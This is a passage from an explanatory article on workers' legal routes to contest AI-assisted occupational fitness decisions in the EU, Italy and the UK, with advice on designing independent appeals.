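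The AI Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows, and the EU did not postpone Article 86. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start on 2 December 2027. A worker who relied on Article 86 before then would have to persuade a court that the right applies even though the classification rules do not yet. The exemption for systems already on the market probably also removes this right for those systems, because the EU's July amendment extends the exemption to the whole regulation.

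Until December 2027, an electrician whose physician made a real decision can still get the file and, like any patient, ask the physician for reasons. But neither the file nor the reasons will necessarily show what the tool contributed.

### The Italian appeal

Italian workers can contest a physician's verdict regardless of how the decision was automated. Under Article 41 of Legislative Decree 81/2008, the physician must give the verdict in writing to the worker and the employer. The worker, the employer or a job applicant the physician assessed can appeal within 30 days to the local public authority that supervises workplace safety.

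The authority can order further examinations and then confirm, change or revoke the verdict. A Regione Piemonte guide for staff who record appeals describes a commission that meets and summons the worker. The reviewers are therefore outside the company and its health service, and they can see the worker in person as well as read the file. A worker can also appeal a verdict that is too lenient, for instance if a physician clears them to work on pylons even though they feel dizzy on ladders.

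The article doesn't say that an appeal suspends the verdict, so an electrician may be off the job while waiting for the outcome. A separate rule requires the employer to move an unfit worker to other duties where possible, at the same pay. Workers who can be moved can therefore afford to appeal, but the rule doesn't help much in a small firm with no other work to offer.

Article 41 does not require the physician to tell the worker or the authority that a tool drafted the verdict. An electrician who doesn't know that the record lists the fainting episode twice may appeal on the ground that they feel well, and the commission may then examine their heart instead of checking the record.

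### Human review of platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive offers a faster review to people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, and couriers in countries that missed the deadline may not yet be able to enforce these rights against a private platform.

Under the directive, a platform must explain any decision that an automated system makes or supports, and provide a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss it. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and reasoned reply.

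If a delivery app lowers a courier's safety score after several sudden stops and suspends the account, the courier can explain that a road was under repair, and someone at the platform must answer within two weeks. The directive also bans platforms from using automated systems to infer a worker's state of health or disability. An app that inferred from slower cycling that a courier had a bad knee would break the law even if a person checked the result.

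The Italian appeal has independent reviewers but doesn't guarantee workers information about the tool. The platform procedure guarantees them reasons and a quick answer, but the platform reviews its own decision. A good system for fitness decisions would combine written reasons on the first day with a review by an outside doctor.

### The United Kingdom since 2025

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British limits on automated decisions. Since February 2026, organisations can make most decisions that significantly affect people without human involvement, provided they inform those people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But a solely automated decision based on health data still needs explicit consent, or both a contractual or legal reason and a substantial public interest.

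These limits don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, but in judging this, organisations must consider how much the decision relied on profiling. That counts against the physician who restricts 98 of 100 flagged workers after a glance. British courts may take the two EU rulings into account but don't have to follow them. The law also allows decisions without meaningful human involvement if the worker explicitly consents, so a service might ask an anxious employee to sign a form instead of giving a doctor time to examine them.

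Britain has no equivalent of Article 86 and, unlike Italy, no general right of appeal to a public body. For certain hazardous substances, a worker whom a doctor suspends from exposure has 28 days to ask the Health and Safety Executive for a review. Otherwise, the worker can use the employer's grievance procedure, seek a second opinion or bring a discrimination claim. Healey and colleagues recommend a documented appeals process with a clear pathway, but they don't say who should hear the appeal or how quickly.

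In Britain, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, tells them to offer patients a copy of a report for an employer before sending it. An electrician who sees that the report wrongly lists two fainting episodes can correct it before the employer reads it and before any appeal is necessary.

### What an appeal reviewer needs

A reviewer who receives the same file, reads the first verdict and runs the same tool will probably repeat the error. The file would still show one fainting episode as two in two days, so both doctors' opinions and the LLM's output would support keeping the worker off pylons. This agreement would not be independent confirmation, because it would all rest on the same duplicated entry.

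The reviewer should therefore start with the worker by taking a history, examining them and finding out what the job involves, visiting the site if necessary. The reviewer should write down a provisional view before reading the first decision, the tool's draft and inputs, or the first physician's notes, and then check where the two assessments differ. If the worker says something happened once but the file records two occurrences, the reviewer can look up the original clinic entry.

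The reviewer must be someone other than the first physician and must not depend on the same manager for work. They must also be able to correct the record as well as the decision. Otherwise the tool will find two fainting episodes again next year, and the electrician will have to appeal again.

### How often workers appeal and succeed

Nobody appears to have published figures on appeals against fitness decisions informed by an AI tool. Older research predates LLMs. For example, *Analisi dei ricorsi "avverso giudizio del Medico Competente (M.C.)"*, by Marsala, Morici and colleagues, covers appeals in Palermo from 2008 to 2010. Current records may not help either. Under Piedmont's guide, staff leave the field for the reason blank, so those entries can't show how many workers blamed a tool. Adding a field for whether AI informed the decision would take very little work.

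American health insurance gives an idea of what such figures might look like. The research organisation KFF found that in 2023, patients in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans for older Americans, appealed 11.7% of refusals to authorise treatment in advance. Insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that rate can't be applied to all refusals.

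If workers appealed and won at the same rates as patients, about 12 of every 100 wrongly restricted workers would appeal and about ten would succeed, leaving about 90 with their restrictions. Workers may appeal less often than patients because they have to keep working for the employer they are challenging, or more often because their wages are at stake.

A health service that loses an appeal should therefore check whether the same fault affected people who never asked for a review.
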